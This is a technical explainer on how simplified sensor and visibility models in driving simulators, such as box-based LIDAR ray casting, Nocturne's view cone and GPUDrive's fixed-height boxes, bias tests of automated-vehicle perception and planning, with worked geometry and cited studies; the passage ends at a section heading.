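# How simplified sensor models in driving simulators bias tests of perception and planning

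## What a simulated sensor computes and what it leaves out

A driving simulator is a computer program that moves a virtual vehicle through a virtual road scene. Developers of automated vehicles use simulators to test the software that perceives the road and chooses the vehicle's path, because road testing alone would take too long. *Challenges in Virtual Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Vijay and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that a vehicle might have to drive at least 11 billion miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate 20 per cent better than a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Simulation also lets developers repeat dangerous situations without putting anyone in front of a real car.

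The software under test receives information about the virtual scene only through the simulator's sensor model, the part of the program that computes what a camera, radar or laser scanner would report. Sensor models are nearly always simpler than real sensors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. The survey covers 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications. Perception is the aspect they examine most often, and 84 of them deal with it alone.

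### One moment of driving

Suppose a car is travelling along a street at 10 metres per second. A van is stopped at the right-hand kerb, and a pedestrian in front of the van is about to cross. The simulator stores each object's position, size and speed, with some description of its shape.

The sensor model turns the scene into sensor data. For a LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, the data are a set of 3D points called a point cloud. A detector searches the points for road users and draws a cuboid, called a bounding box, around each one it finds. Forecasting software predicts where each box will go, and the planner picks a path and a speed. At the end of the run, a scoring rule assigns the drive a result, such as "collision" or "no collision".

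In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues tested a system of this kind. It takes in the last half second of data from three LIDARs, forecasts each detected road user's movement over the next six seconds, and plans five seconds ahead by comparing candidate paths for safety, comfort and progress along the route.

An error early in the chain can affect every later stage. If too few points land on the pedestrian, the detector draws no box, the forecasting software predicts no path for the pedestrian, and the planner holds its speed. The car travels another metre with each tenth of a second of delay. But if the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the car may drive exactly the same path with or without the missing box. So a flaw in the simulated points, a flaw in the detections and a changed test result are separate findings, and each needs its own evidence.

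How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of test. In a closed-loop test, the planner's decision moves the virtual car, and the simulator computes the next sensor reading from the new position. In an open-loop test, the scene unfolds as recorded or scripted, whatever the planner decides. Manivasagam and colleagues chose open loop because it keeps all the other traffic identical when they swap simulated sensor data for real data. However, errors don't accumulate in an open-loop test. In closed loop, a car that brakes late has a different view of the street one second later, and the original error may then grow or vanish.

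### How a spinning LIDAR measures

A LIDAR sends out a short pulse of infrared light and waits for the reflection. If the reflection arrives after a time Δt, the distance to the surface is

d = c·Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. A pulse that returns after 133 billionths of a second has hit something 20 metres away. The sensor also has a record of its own position o and of the direction r in which it fired, an arrow of length one. The measured point is therefore o + r·d.

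A spinning LIDAR has a column of lasers, each fixed at a different elevation angle. The column rotates and fires at regular angular steps. A full turn, or sweep, typically takes about 100 milliseconds, so different parts of one point cloud are measured at slightly different times. In that time, a car on a motorway moves three metres.

The elevation angles of a lidar's lasers affect how many scan lines cross a distant road user. The RoboSense Ruby Plus has 128 lasers spread over 40 degrees, but it places 104 of them in a band of about 10 degrees around the horizon, where distant road users appear. The open-source simulator CARLA, which Lambertenghi and colleagues found most often in their survey, spaces its lasers evenly. A tester who copies the number of lasers and the field of view from the data sheet into CARLA gets one laser every 0.3 degrees, while the real sensor has one every 0.1 degrees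 near the horizon. By geometry, about 19 of the real sensor's scan lines cross a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres, compared with about six in the simulator.

*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of spacing a simulated lidar's lasers evenly. The team recorded a car, and then a pedestrian, moving away from a stationary Ruby Plus lidar at walking pace, counted the points inside the bounding box at each distance, and repeated the scene in CARLA. With even spacing, the simulated car collected far too many points within 30 metres, and the count then fell too fast. The team scored each match on a scale where 1 means identical counts and 0 means an average error of 100 per cent or more. Even spacing scored 0.27 for the car and 0.21 for the pedestrian. When the team edited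 CARLA's source code to give each laser its true angle, the scores rose to 0.71 and 0.56.

The analysis covered one run per combination and did not include a detector, so it shows an error in the points but not how that error would affect detection. The error for the car changes sign with distance, which suggests that such a simulator might make nearby cars too easy to detect and distant ones too hard.

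### Casting a ray at a box

Most simulators imitate a laser pulse by ray casting. They replace the pulse with a straight ray o + r·d, where o is the sensor's position and r is the ray's direction, and compute the smallest distance d at which the ray meets a surface. The ray ends at that first hit, which becomes a point in the point cloud.

The simplest object to test is a box, which fills the space between three pairs of parallel planes (front and back, left and right, top and bottom). *Axis-Normalized Ray-Box Intersection* (Friederichs, Benthin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test. For each axis, the test subtracts the ray's starting coordinate from the coordinates of the two planes and divides by the component of the ray's direction along that axis. The smaller result is the distance at which the ray enters the space between the planes, and the larger is the distance at which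 it leaves. The ray is inside the box only while it is between all three pairs, so it enters the box at the largest of the three entry distances and leaves at the smallest of the three exit distances. If that entry distance is greater than the exit distance, the ray misses the box.

In the van example, x points ahead of the car, y to the right and z upwards, and the sensor is 1.6 metres above the origin. The ray is horizontal and points slightly to the right, with r = (0.96, 0.28, 0).

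| Axis | Van's box (m) | Direction r | Ray enters at d | Ray leaves at d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 12.00 to 16.80 | 0.96 | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| y | 4.62 to 6.58 | 0.28 | 16.5 m | 23.5 m |
| z | 0 to 2.40 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The z axis needs a special rule because the ray is horizontal, and the usual calculation would divide by zero. *Ray - Box Intersection*, a teaching page from the computer-graphics association SIGGRAPH, gives the rule that a ray parallel to a pair of planes misses the box unless it starts between them. This ray starts at a height of 1.6 metres, between the planes at 0 and 2.4, so the z planes do not rule out a hit. The ray enters the box at 16.5 metres and leaves at 17.5, so the simulator records a hit and places a point on the van's side at (15.84, 4.62, 1.60). If the van had stood 1.2 metres further back, toward the sensor, the ray would have missed, because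 it would have left the x planes at 16.25 metres, before reaching the y planes.

The pedestrian is also represented by a box, which extends from 19.20 to 19.68 metres ahead and from 5.32 to 5.88 metres to the right, and is 1.75 metres tall. By the same arithmetic, the ray's line enters this box at 20 metres and leaves it at 20.5. The line crosses both boxes, but the ray stops at its first hit, so it produces no point on the pedestrian.

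Suppose the front metre of the real van is a bonnet 1.2 metres high, a shape the simulator's box leaves out. A real pulse would pass 40 centimetres above the bonnet, reach the pedestrian and return a distance of 20 metres. The simulator has therefore produced excess occlusion, hiding someone the real sensor would have detected. Neighbouring rays do little to correct this, because at the sensor's height the box covers about 87 per cent of the pedestrian's width, whereas the tall part of the real van would cover about 38 per cent.

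These figures come from the geometry of an invented scene, and an experiment would be needed to show whether a detector would have found the pedestrian in either case. A box also has a second effect, which may be in the opposite direction. Its flat, solid faces return a point for every ray that hits them, whereas a real car's windows and slanted panels send some pulses elsewhere. The boxed vehicle may therefore be easier to detect than a real one, while everything behind it becomes harder to detect. It may not be easier to detect if the detector was trained on real cars and its training data contained no flat walls of points.

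Rendering programs in computer graphics first test whether a ray hits the box around an object, and they test the detailed shape inside only if it does. Friederichs and colleagues point out that a single image can require billions of these ray-box tests. A box-based sensor model runs the box test but skips the test of the detailed shape.

Ray casting against detailed shapes also leaves things out. In the basic version, every ray that hits a surface returns exactly one point. Real pulses sometimes hit a surface but fade below the detection threshold, so no return is recorded, which is called ray drop. They also sometimes strike glass or leaves and produce several points, called multi-echo returns. Many simulators also freeze traffic for the length of a sweep.

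### How much of the sensor to simulate

A tester can cut into the chain at several places. The table orders the choices from the most sensing to the least.

| What the driving software receives | What goes missing | What the tester gains |
|---|---|---|
| Point cloud from detailed surfaces | Often ray drop, multi-echo returns and movement during a sweep | A test of the whole chain, detector included |
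| Point cloud from boxes | The same effects, and every view over a bonnet, under a chassis or through a window | Much less computation, and no 3D models to build |
| List of visible objects | The points, and with them the detector's misses, false alarms and misplaced boxes | A cheap planner test that keeps some occlusion |
| Perfect object list | Sensing altogether, including occlusion and limited range | Speed, repeatability and full control of the planner's input |

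The third row includes simulators that give a virtual human driver a view cone, which limits how far and how wide the driver can see. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, has a format for the last row. Its Open Simulation Interface, which carries data between simulation programs, has a "GroundTruth" message that describes all simulated objects exactly, and separate messages for sensor data.

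*State-of-the-Art Sensor Models for Virtual Testing* (Schlager, Muckenhuber and colleagues, 2020) sorts sensor models into three classes. Low-fidelity models turn one object list into another, using only geometry such as the field of view. Medium-fidelity models add detection probabilities and some physics. High-fidelity models render the 3D scene and output raw sensor data. These labels are best read as descriptions of inputs and outputs. CARLA's evenly spaced LIDAR belongs in the high-fidelity class because it renders a 3D scene into a point cloud, yet it scored 0.27 against the real sensor.

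Testers accept simplified sensor models largely to save money and time. In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that sensor simulation is expensive and still far from real data, while a test engineer can sketch boxes and trajectories in minutes. More detail also does not automatically make a test more faithful. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a physically accurate sensor model may run too slowly to keep up with real time, and the delay can itself alter how the driving software responds.

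*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed gained from simpler simulation by running the same scenarios in pairs of simulators. In an emergency-braking test with a crossing pedestrian, a simple simulator that supplied perfect object data ran 1.8 times faster than CARLA with LIDAR perception and detailed vehicle physics. In tests of a motorway planner, which used a different pair of simulators, the simpler one ran 4 times faster.

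The faster simulator can also give a different result on whether a scenario is safe. Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict, before each run, whether the two simulators would agree, and used the slow one whenever the classifier predicted disagreement. In the same amount of time, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as running everything in the slow simulator. That is a good argument for fast simulators, provided someone has checked where they go wrong. It is weaker evidence about sensors in particular, because the fast simulators also simplified the vehicle's motion, and because the failures were confirmed only in the more detailed simulator, not on a real road.

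### The measures

Testers compare a detector's box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area or volume the two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. If two boxes seen from above each measure 4 metres by 2 and one is shifted forward by a metre, they share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. Manivasagam and colleagues require 0.7 for a match, so this one-metre error would make an otherwise correct detection count as both a miss and a false alarm.

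Once a threshold is fixed, recall is the share of real road users that the detector found, and precision is the share of its boxes that match a real road user. If a detector draws eight boxes in a scene with ten road users, and six of the boxes are correct, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.75. Detectors give each box a confidence score, and accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number by averaging precision over the whole range of recall. A perfect detector has an AP of 1.

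The domain gap is the difference in a system's behaviour between simulated and real input for the same scene. Testers can measure it as the difference between a detector's average precision (AP) on real and simulated data, but this can miss important differences. If the detector misses only a pedestrian in the real data and only a parked van in the simulated data, recall is the same in both, but the car may drive very differently in each case. Comparing the two sets of detections box by box is stricter. For planning, testers compare the two planned paths and measure the distance between the car's positions at a fixed time ahead, such as five seconds.

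Collision rate, the share of runs that end in a crash, is the metric closest to what people care about, but it also depends on a convention for assigning fault. *AETHER* (2026), a closed-loop testbed built from recorded drives, counts a collision as the tested vehicle's fault unless that vehicle was stationary or a faster one hit it from behind. Under such a rule, a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent object and is then hit from behind is not counted as at fault.

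### Why bias is worse than noise

Simulated test results vary from run to run because traffic, timing and starting positions vary. Adding runs shrinks this random error but does not shrink a bias, which is an error that pushes every run the same way. Suppose a planner would collide in 4 per cent of runs with a real sensor and in 6 per cent with a box-based one. After 100 simulated runs the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, too large to reveal the difference. After 10,000 runs it is about 0.24 points, but the estimate is still centred on 6 per cent instead of 4. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise note, in discussing uncertainty estimates, that repeating a simulation does not remove a systematic modelling error.

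A simulator that is easier than reality creates what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, where the system passes in simulation and fails on the road. One that is harder than reality creates false alarms, and engineers spend their time on faults that belong to the simulator. A perfect object list usually makes the system look better than it is, because it removes any chance of missing a road user. Excess occlusion seems to penalize the system, since road users appear later than they should.

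The effect on test results depends on the planner. One that slows down whenever something blocks its view will slow down more often among vehicles modeled as boxes than among real vans, and may collide less in simulation than it would on the street. Comparisons between planners can also be biased. A planner built to tolerate missed detections gains no advantage from that when the simulated sensor detects everything, and a planner without the safeguard may score higher.

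Geometry can therefore suggest a bias in the sensor model's output, but only an experiment can show whether that bias changes the test result. Such experiments appear to be scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements in the 235 studies they surveyed into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and three report all four. The survey's data are not enough to determine how many of these studies trace a sensor discrepancy to a changed test result.

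## Nocturne: human vision as a cone in a flat world

A simulator can skip sensor data and work out directly which objects a driver would see. *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) does this for human drivers. It moves cars around a two-dimensional map and gives each simulated driver, or agent, a list of the vehicles and road features in its view. The team wanted to study how drivers coordinate at merges and four-way stops when no driver can see everything, and rendering camera images for each one would have been too slow.

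Later researchers have used Nocturne to train agents that play the human drivers around an automated vehicle under test, although it was not designed to test a particular vehicle. If those agents see too little or too much, the vehicle is tested in unrealistic traffic.

### Which objects an agent can see

Each agent has a view cone 120 degrees wide and 80 metres long. Nocturne casts rays from the agent towards the objects inside the cone. An object counts as visible if at least one ray reaches it without first crossing a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The agent then receives the object's exact position, speed, heading, length and width.

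Vehicles in Nocturne are rectangles without height, so a low sports car blocks the view as completely as a lorry. Vinitsky and colleagues call this "overly pessimal", because a real driver can sometimes see over a bonnet, and someone in a tall car can see over a small one. The exception is stop signs, which are always visible inside the cone, even behind a lorry, on the assumption that real signs are tall enough to be seen above traffic.

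Under this rule, an agent can also see too much. Only road users block a ray, and the map contains lane lines, road edges, crossings and speed bumps but no buildings or hedges. An agent approaching a street corner can therefore see cars that a house would hide from a real driver.

Counting an object as visible when a single ray reaches it is also generous. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in front of a stopped van, the van's box hides all but a strip of the pedestrian a quarter of a degree wide. Under Nocturne's rule, that strip would give the agent the pedestrian's exact position and speed. If the van stood 8 centimetres further into the road, the agent would receive no information about the pedestrian. A real driver's chance of noticing the pedestrian would change much more gradually.

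Agents can turn their heads up to 90 degrees to either side, and the cone turns with the head. In the team's reinforcement-learning experiments, the agent chose one of five head-turning settings alongside steering and acceleration. When the agent looks fully left, the cone covers 30 to 150 degrees left of the car's heading, so the agent can't see the road straight ahead. No head position covers the 60 degrees directly behind the car.

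### How Nocturne computes visibility quickly

Training an agent can take billions of steps, so each visibility check has to be fast. An average scene has about 30 vehicles and 16,000 road points, and casting rays at all of them for every agent would waste most of the computation.

Nocturne stores the road users in a bounding volume hierarchy, a tree in which each branch has a box that encloses everything below it. If a box lies outside the area of interest, the program skips all its contents at once. Nocturne stores the road points in a range tree, which sorts them by their two coordinates so that the program can quickly find those inside a given rectangle.

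Both searches use the smallest rectangle, aligned with the map's axes, that encloses the cone. For an agent facing along one axis, this rectangle measures 80 by 139 metres and has about 1.65 times the area of the cone. Nocturne then casts rays only towards the candidates it found there, which allows the simulator to run at more than 2,000 steps per second. The searches only narrow down the candidates, so any bias in what an agent sees comes from the visibility rule.

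By default, the agent's list has room for the 16 nearest visible road users, 500 road points and four stop signs. In dense traffic, an agent may therefore miss a vehicle that passed the visibility check.

### How the cone compares with human sight

Vinitsky and colleagues chose 120 degrees because it is roughly the range that both eyes can see at once. The whole visual field is much wider, at over 200 degrees horizontally and 125 degrees vertically (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*). Only the central 5 degrees or so are sharp. *Comparison of visual requirements and regulations for obtaining a driving license* puts peripheral vision at 3 to 5 per cent of the sharpness of central vision, which is enough to detect an object and turn the eyes towards it.

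Human drivers therefore often know that something is there without knowing what it is. One cause is crowding, which makes objects hard to identify when others are close beside them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of a driver who notices a group of pedestrians at the kerb with peripheral vision but can't identify them. A Nocturne agent, by contrast, either receives an object's exact data or doesn't know the object is there.

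Researchers on driving often use a narrower measure called the useful field of view, the area from which a person can take in information without moving the eyes. The classic figure is 30 degrees across, a quarter of the width of Nocturne's cone. But Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, call it a misconception that people perceive only what lies within about 15 degrees of their point of gaze. Their review of 60 studies found that people use the rest of the visual field to monitor road edges and traffic signs, and can even steer with it. Peripheral vision is still a poor substitute for looking directly at something. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite experiments in which drivers who had to rely on it reacted slowly when the car ahead braked.

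The area in which a driver notices things also changes from moment to moment. Biswas (2024), in *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving*, asked ten licensed drivers to follow road signs through a virtual city and press a paddle whenever a red ball appeared for a quarter of a second. The balls they missed were on average 20 degrees above their point of gaze, compared with 13 degrees for the balls they noticed. Among six other people who did the task without driving, the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers were also worse at noticing balls that appeared just after an eye movement. Nocturne's cone keeps the same shape whatever the agent is doing, and the benchmark's rules set no limit on how fast the head may turn.

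Drivers can fail to notice an object in plain view. In "looked but failed to see" crashes, a driver at a T-junction typically pulls out in front of an approaching motorcycle, bicycle or car. A Nocturne agent can pull out because it plans badly, but it cannot overlook a motorcycle that passed the visibility check.

The cone is most clearly too restrictive behind the car, because agents have no mirrors. If a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane, and lanes are 3.5 metres wide, an agent looking fully over its shoulder would first see that car when it was about 8 metres behind. A human driver could have been watching it in the mirror for several seconds by then. When changing lanes, Nocturne agents may therefore cause conflicts that real drivers would avoid.

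### Whether 80 metres is far enough

The 80-metre limit can be compared with the distance a car needs to stop,

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs about 77 metres, just within the limit. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it needs 105 metres. A driver at that speed who first saw a stationary car 80 metres ahead would hit it at about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

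The limit was tighter for the agents in the team's reinforcement-learning experiments. The benchmark allows braking at 6 m/s², but these agents could brake at no more than 3 m/s². Even with no reaction time, they could stop within 80 metres only from speeds below about 22 m/s (79 km/h).

A stationary obstacle on a fast road is the hardest case, but Nocturne probably contains few of these, since most of its scenes are roundabouts, junctions without traffic lights, arterial roads and car parks. The 80-metre limit can still matter at a junction. A car approaching at 20 m/s comes into range only four seconds before it arrives, which is too late for a driver who needs six seconds to turn across its path. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that people can see well beyond 80 metres and that Nocturne's rules may make some scenes unsolvable.

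### Vehicles the recording car never saw

Nocturne's data introduces another bias, which a better model of human sight would not remove. The scenes come from the Waymo Motion dataset, which contains 487,004 nine-second snippets that Waymo's sensor-equipped cars recorded in traffic. A vehicle appears in a snippet only while the Waymo car could detect it. If a lorry comes between the two, the vehicle disappears from the data and may reappear a second later. A vehicle that stayed hidden for the whole snippet is missing from the data.

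The benchmark includes only vehicles that are present at the start of a snippet, because a car that suddenly appeared in front of an agent could cause an unavoidable crash. Vinitsky and colleagues also dropped all scenes with traffic lights, because the Waymo car often detected too few of the lights to infer the state of the others. That left 134,453 snippets, or 28 per cent. They also removed pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements are hard to model. The filtering makes the scenes consistent but emptier, since it discards real vehicles that came into view partway through.

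The missing vehicles still affect how the remaining ones behave. Each agent's goal is to reach the position, speed and heading that the recorded driver had at the end of the snippet. Some agents must therefore stop in the middle of a highway for no visible reason, often because the recorded driver had stopped behind a queue that the Waymo car could not see.

An emptier scene should usually be easier to drive through, and *DriveE2E* (2025) tested this in a different simulator. Its scenes come from roadside sensors that cover a whole junction, so the researchers could remove the road users that a car's own cameras would have missed and repeat the closed-loop tests. Driving scores generally rose, with larger gains when more road users were removed, but the score of one driving model, TCP, fell from 48.47 to 46.66. The same bias probably makes Nocturne's scenes easier too, but nobody appears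 to have measured by how much.

Hidden vehicles also cause problems for software that learns to simulate traffic from recorded paths. *AutoWorld* (2026) sorted scenes from nuPlan, another dataset recorded from a moving car, by how much of the traffic was hidden from that car. In the scenes with the most hidden traffic, a model that used only the recorded paths had a collision rate of 58 per cent. Adding the LIDAR data cut this to 43 per cent, so the raw sensor data contained useful information that the recorded paths left out.

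### What the baseline experiments measured

Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents in two ways. In reinforcement learning, agents learned by trial and error, with rewards for approaching and reaching their goals. They practised for 3 billion steps, which took about two days. They all shared one driving policy, but each acted on its own view. In behavioural cloning, agents learned to copy the actions of the recorded drivers. The team ran each method five times and tested the agents on the same 200 scenes, which were not used in training. Agents had eight seconds to reach their goals.

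| Driver | Collided with a vehicle or road edge | Reached the goal | Average distance from the recorded driver's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers, replayed | 4.9% | 100% | 0 m |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.3% | 71.7% | 3.1 m |
| Behavioural cloning | 38.2% | 25.3% | 5.6 m |

The recorded drivers "collide" in 4.9 per cent of cases when Nocturne replays them. Real crashes are far rarer, so nearly all of these collisions must come from errors in the boxes, the recorded paths or the mapped road edges. Some of the agents' collisions probably have the same cause.

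None of the experiments isolates the effect of the visibility model. The two kinds of agent had different cones, because the recordings contain no head movements and the team therefore gave the cloned agents a fixed 180-degree view. But the agents also differed in training method, memory and amount of training data, so the gap in the table can't be attributed to the cone. The team did vary the number of training scenes and also tested removing the target speed from the goal. Removing the target speed raised the reinforcement-learning agents' collision rate to 29.3 per cent.

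Collisions were more common when a vehicle's recorded path crossed the paths of others. Vinitsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents coordinate badly. Blocked views may have contributed, since vehicles are also likely to hide one another in crossing traffic. Separating the two explanations would require training and testing the same agents in the same scenes with and without occlusion. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the effect of limited visibility in Nocturne was unknown because nobody had removed it for comparison.

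### When cone-limited agents play the human drivers

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used Nocturne to train agents as stand-ins for human drivers. They widened the cone to 180 degrees, kept the 80-metre range and left out head turning. Agents trained only to reach their goals collided in 4.0 per cent of cases when they drove among copies of themselves, and in 24.2 per cent when a single agent drove among replayed human recordings. For agents also trained to stay close to human driving behaviour, the rates were 3.0 and 10.1 per cent.

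The cone was the same in all these runs, so the differences don't measure its effect. Part of the increase occurs because replayed cars can't react to anyone. But the results show how strongly a collision rate can depend on the other drivers, which is a good reason to check what those drivers can see.

Suppose an automated vehicle approaches a side road where a simulated human is waiting to turn, with a parked car between them. A real driver might see the approaching vehicle over the parked car's bonnet and wait. An agent whose view is blocked by a flat rectangle might pull out, and the planner under test would face an emergency that would not have happened on a real street. Agents trained by trial and error may instead have learned, like the cautious planner described earlier, to wait whenever something blocks their view, which would make the test too easy.

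Agents that copy human drivers have a different problem, which Grislain and colleagues call the imitation gap. The human acted on information that the agent doesn't receive. If a driver joins a road confidently because it is clear for 150 metres, an agent that sees only 80 metres may learn to join just as confidently without being able to check the rest. Grislain and colleagues demonstrated this in a simple maze, where an agent that could see only nearby squares learned from a demonstrator that always knew where the goal was, and so never learned to search. When the demonstrator had the same limited view, the agent quickly learned the best strategy.

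The same team then added limited views, including cones, to Waymax, a simulator that also uses Waymo's recordings. They report that agents can fail to learn to drive safely by imitation alone when their perception differs from a human's, and that penalizing collisions and leaving the road largely corrects this.

*In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) varied the width of the cone. Its simulated driver followed fixed rules on a busy eight-lane motorway and could see 40 metres ahead. In one set of runs, the surrounding cars adjusted their speed to stay in the driver's view. In those runs, the driver had 3.90 collisions per minute with a 30-degree cone, 1.50 with 60 degrees and 1.00 with 90 degrees. With the narrowest cone, it mostly hit vehicles it never saw.

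This is good evidence that the width of a cone can change a test result, but the size of the effect may be different in Nocturne. The surrounding cars also responded to the cone, so their behaviour differed between runs too. The driver changed lanes whenever it believed a faster lane was free and took no extra care when its view was narrow, though a trained agent might. Fu and colleagues also tested 12 people who drove with part of the screen masked, but they compared different kinds of traffic and did not report results for each cone width.

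*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a circle instead of a cone. Its agents receive information from within 50 metres in every direction and have no memory of earlier moments, which the paper describes as "semi-realistic limits on human perception". The circle gives agents the rear view that Nocturne's agents lack, but its range is shorter. With the same reaction time and braking as before, agents can stop within 50 metres only from speeds up to about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h.

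## GPUDrive: LIDAR rays cast against boxes of fixed height

Nocturne's cars are flat, so they block the view completely. *GPUDrive* (2024), by Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, presents a simulator in which road users are boxes with a height, and agents can observe them with simulated LIDAR. Nocturne's first author, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on GPUDrive, and both simulators are meant for training agents that negotiate with one another in traffic. Both take their streets, traffic and goals from the same Waymo recordings. GPUDrive's main advance is speed, which comes from running hundreds of scenes at once on a graphics processor.

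Once boxes have a height, an agent might be able to see over a car, depending on how tall the boxes are, where the sensor is mounted and which way the rays point.

### Three ways to observe a street

The simplest mode gives an agent every road user and road point within a fixed radius, even if something blocks the view. Kazemkhani and colleagues call this "somewhat unphysical" and intend it mainly for debugging and quick tests. A second mode imitates the LIDAR of an automated vehicle by casting rays in all directions. A third imitates a human driver by casting rays only inside a cone, which the agent can turn like a head. The cone has much the same limits as Nocturne's.

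In the team's illustration of the modes, the radius is 100 metres, and the LIDAR and the cone each have 3,000 rays, spread around the full circle for the LIDAR and within 120 degrees for the cone. If the rays form a single ring, they are 0.12 degrees apart in the LIDAR mode and 0.04 degrees apart in the cone, so the simulated human has three times the angular resolution of the simulated LIDAR. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in front of a van, the van's box left a strip of the pedestrian a quarter of a degree wide visible. About two rays would land on that strip in the LIDAR mode and about six in the cone.

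### What "fixed height" could mean

Kazemkhani and colleagues warn that the LIDAR observations are "over-conservative" because all objects are boxes of fixed height, while in reality it is often possible to see over a car's bonnet, which is lower than the rest of the body. Vinitsky and colleagues described nearly the same problem in Nocturne, so giving the boxes a height did not solve it.

"Fixed height" could mean that each box is equally tall along its whole length, so a car's box is as high over the bonnet as over the roof. The remark about bonnets fits this meaning. It could also mean that all boxes have the same height, whether they represent a child, a car or a lorry. Kazemkhani and colleagues give no figures for the height of the boxes or the sensor, or for the vertical angle of the rays, so their description fits both meanings.

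The angle of the rays matters as much as the height of the boxes. If all the rays are horizontal, a box taller than the sensor blocks every ray that reaches it, while a lower box blocks none and doesn't appear in the scan. Cars therefore appear only if the rays run below their tops, and each car then hides everything behind it, exactly as in Nocturne. Only rays that slope downwards from above the boxes can pass through a gap over a bonnet.

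A more accurate shape would also complicate the simulator. GPUDrive's collision checks require convex shapes, which have no dents or notches. Seen from the side, a car has a notch above the bonnet, so representing it would take at least two boxes.

### The shadow behind a box

The following calculation assumes sloping rays and a box that is equally tall along its whole length. Put the sensor at height s, and let the far side of the box be at distance d with its top at height h. If the sensor is higher than the box, the lowest ray that clears the box just touches the top of the far side. This ray has dropped by s − h over the distance d, so at a greater distance x its height is

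H = s − (s − h)·x/d

Everything behind the box and below H is hidden.

Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a side road, facing the main road. An automated vehicle approaches along the main road and sees the car from the side. The far side of the car is 12 metres ahead. A child 1.2 metres tall is walking towards the main road beyond the car, 15 metres ahead. The automated vehicle's sensor is on its roof, 1.9 metres above the ground.

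If the simulator represents the waiting car as a box 1.5 metres tall, the hidden height at the child's distance is 1.9 − 0.4 × 15/12 = 1.4 metres, so the child is completely hidden. The real car's bonnet is only 1.0 metre high, so the hidden height behind it is 1.9 − 0.9 × 15/12 = 0.78 metres, which leaves the top 42 centimetres of the child in view. A RoboSense Ruby Plus, whose lasers are 0.1 degrees apart near the horizon, would place about 16 scan lines on that part of the child, though a detector might still miss a child who is only partly visible.

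The same formula gives the depth of the shadow. The 1.5-metre box hides the whole child when the child is standing between 12 and 21 metres from the sensor, but the bonnet never does, because it is lower than the child.

A human driver's eyes are much lower, at about 1.2 metres. The box is taller than that, so the line of sight over it slopes upwards and is limited by the near side of the box instead of the far side. If the waiting car is 1.8 metres wide, its near side is 10.2 metres away, and the box hides everything below 1.2 + 0.3 × 15/10.2 = 1.64 metres.

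| Viewpoint | Hidden below, behind the 1.5 m box | Hidden below, behind the 1.0 m bonnet | Part of the child visible over the bonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sensor, 1.9 m | 1.40 m | 0.78 m | 0.42 m |
| Driver's eye, 1.2 m | 1.64 m | 0.95 m | 0.25 m |

The driver's line of sight over the box rises with distance, so the box hides the child however far away the child is. It would also hide all but the top 11 centimetres of an adult 1.75 metres tall. The box therefore hides more from a simulated human driver than from a simulated roof sensor, although it hides the child from both in this scene.

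### From a hidden child to a late reaction

The delay depends on how long the child stays behind the bonnet. If the bonnet is 1 metre long, its shadow is 1 × 15/12 = 1.25 metres wide at the child's distance, and a child walking at 1.5 metres per second crosses it in 0.83 seconds. A real sensor could detect the child's head and shoulders during that time, but the simulated sensor would not detect the child until the child had walked past the front of the box. At 10 metres per second, the automated vehicle travels 8.3 metres in that time, which is also the distance it would need to stop if it braked at 6 m/s².

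This illustrative calculation assumes that the sensor stays still while the child walks. The automated vehicle is actually moving, and its view past the front of the waiting car widens as it approaches. If the front of that car is 2 metres to the side of the sensor's path, the child comes into view after 0.55 seconds instead of 0.83, by which time the automated vehicle has travelled 5.5 metres.

This difference in delay could determine whether the vehicle passes the test. If we assume that the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it sees the child, and ignore the part of the vehicle ahead of the sensor, it stops 1.2 metres short of the child's path with a delay of 0.55 seconds. With a delay of 0.83 seconds, it crosses the path at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). A real sensor that saw the child over the bonnet would have let it stop 6.7 metres short.

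The size of the error on real streets has to be measured, and researchers in Darmstadt have checked box-based occlusion against a real LIDAR. The calculation shows that the error is large enough to matter in some scenes. In others it would make no difference, for example if the child stopped at the kerb or the waiting car were a van with hardly any bonnet.

### Boxes can also reveal too much

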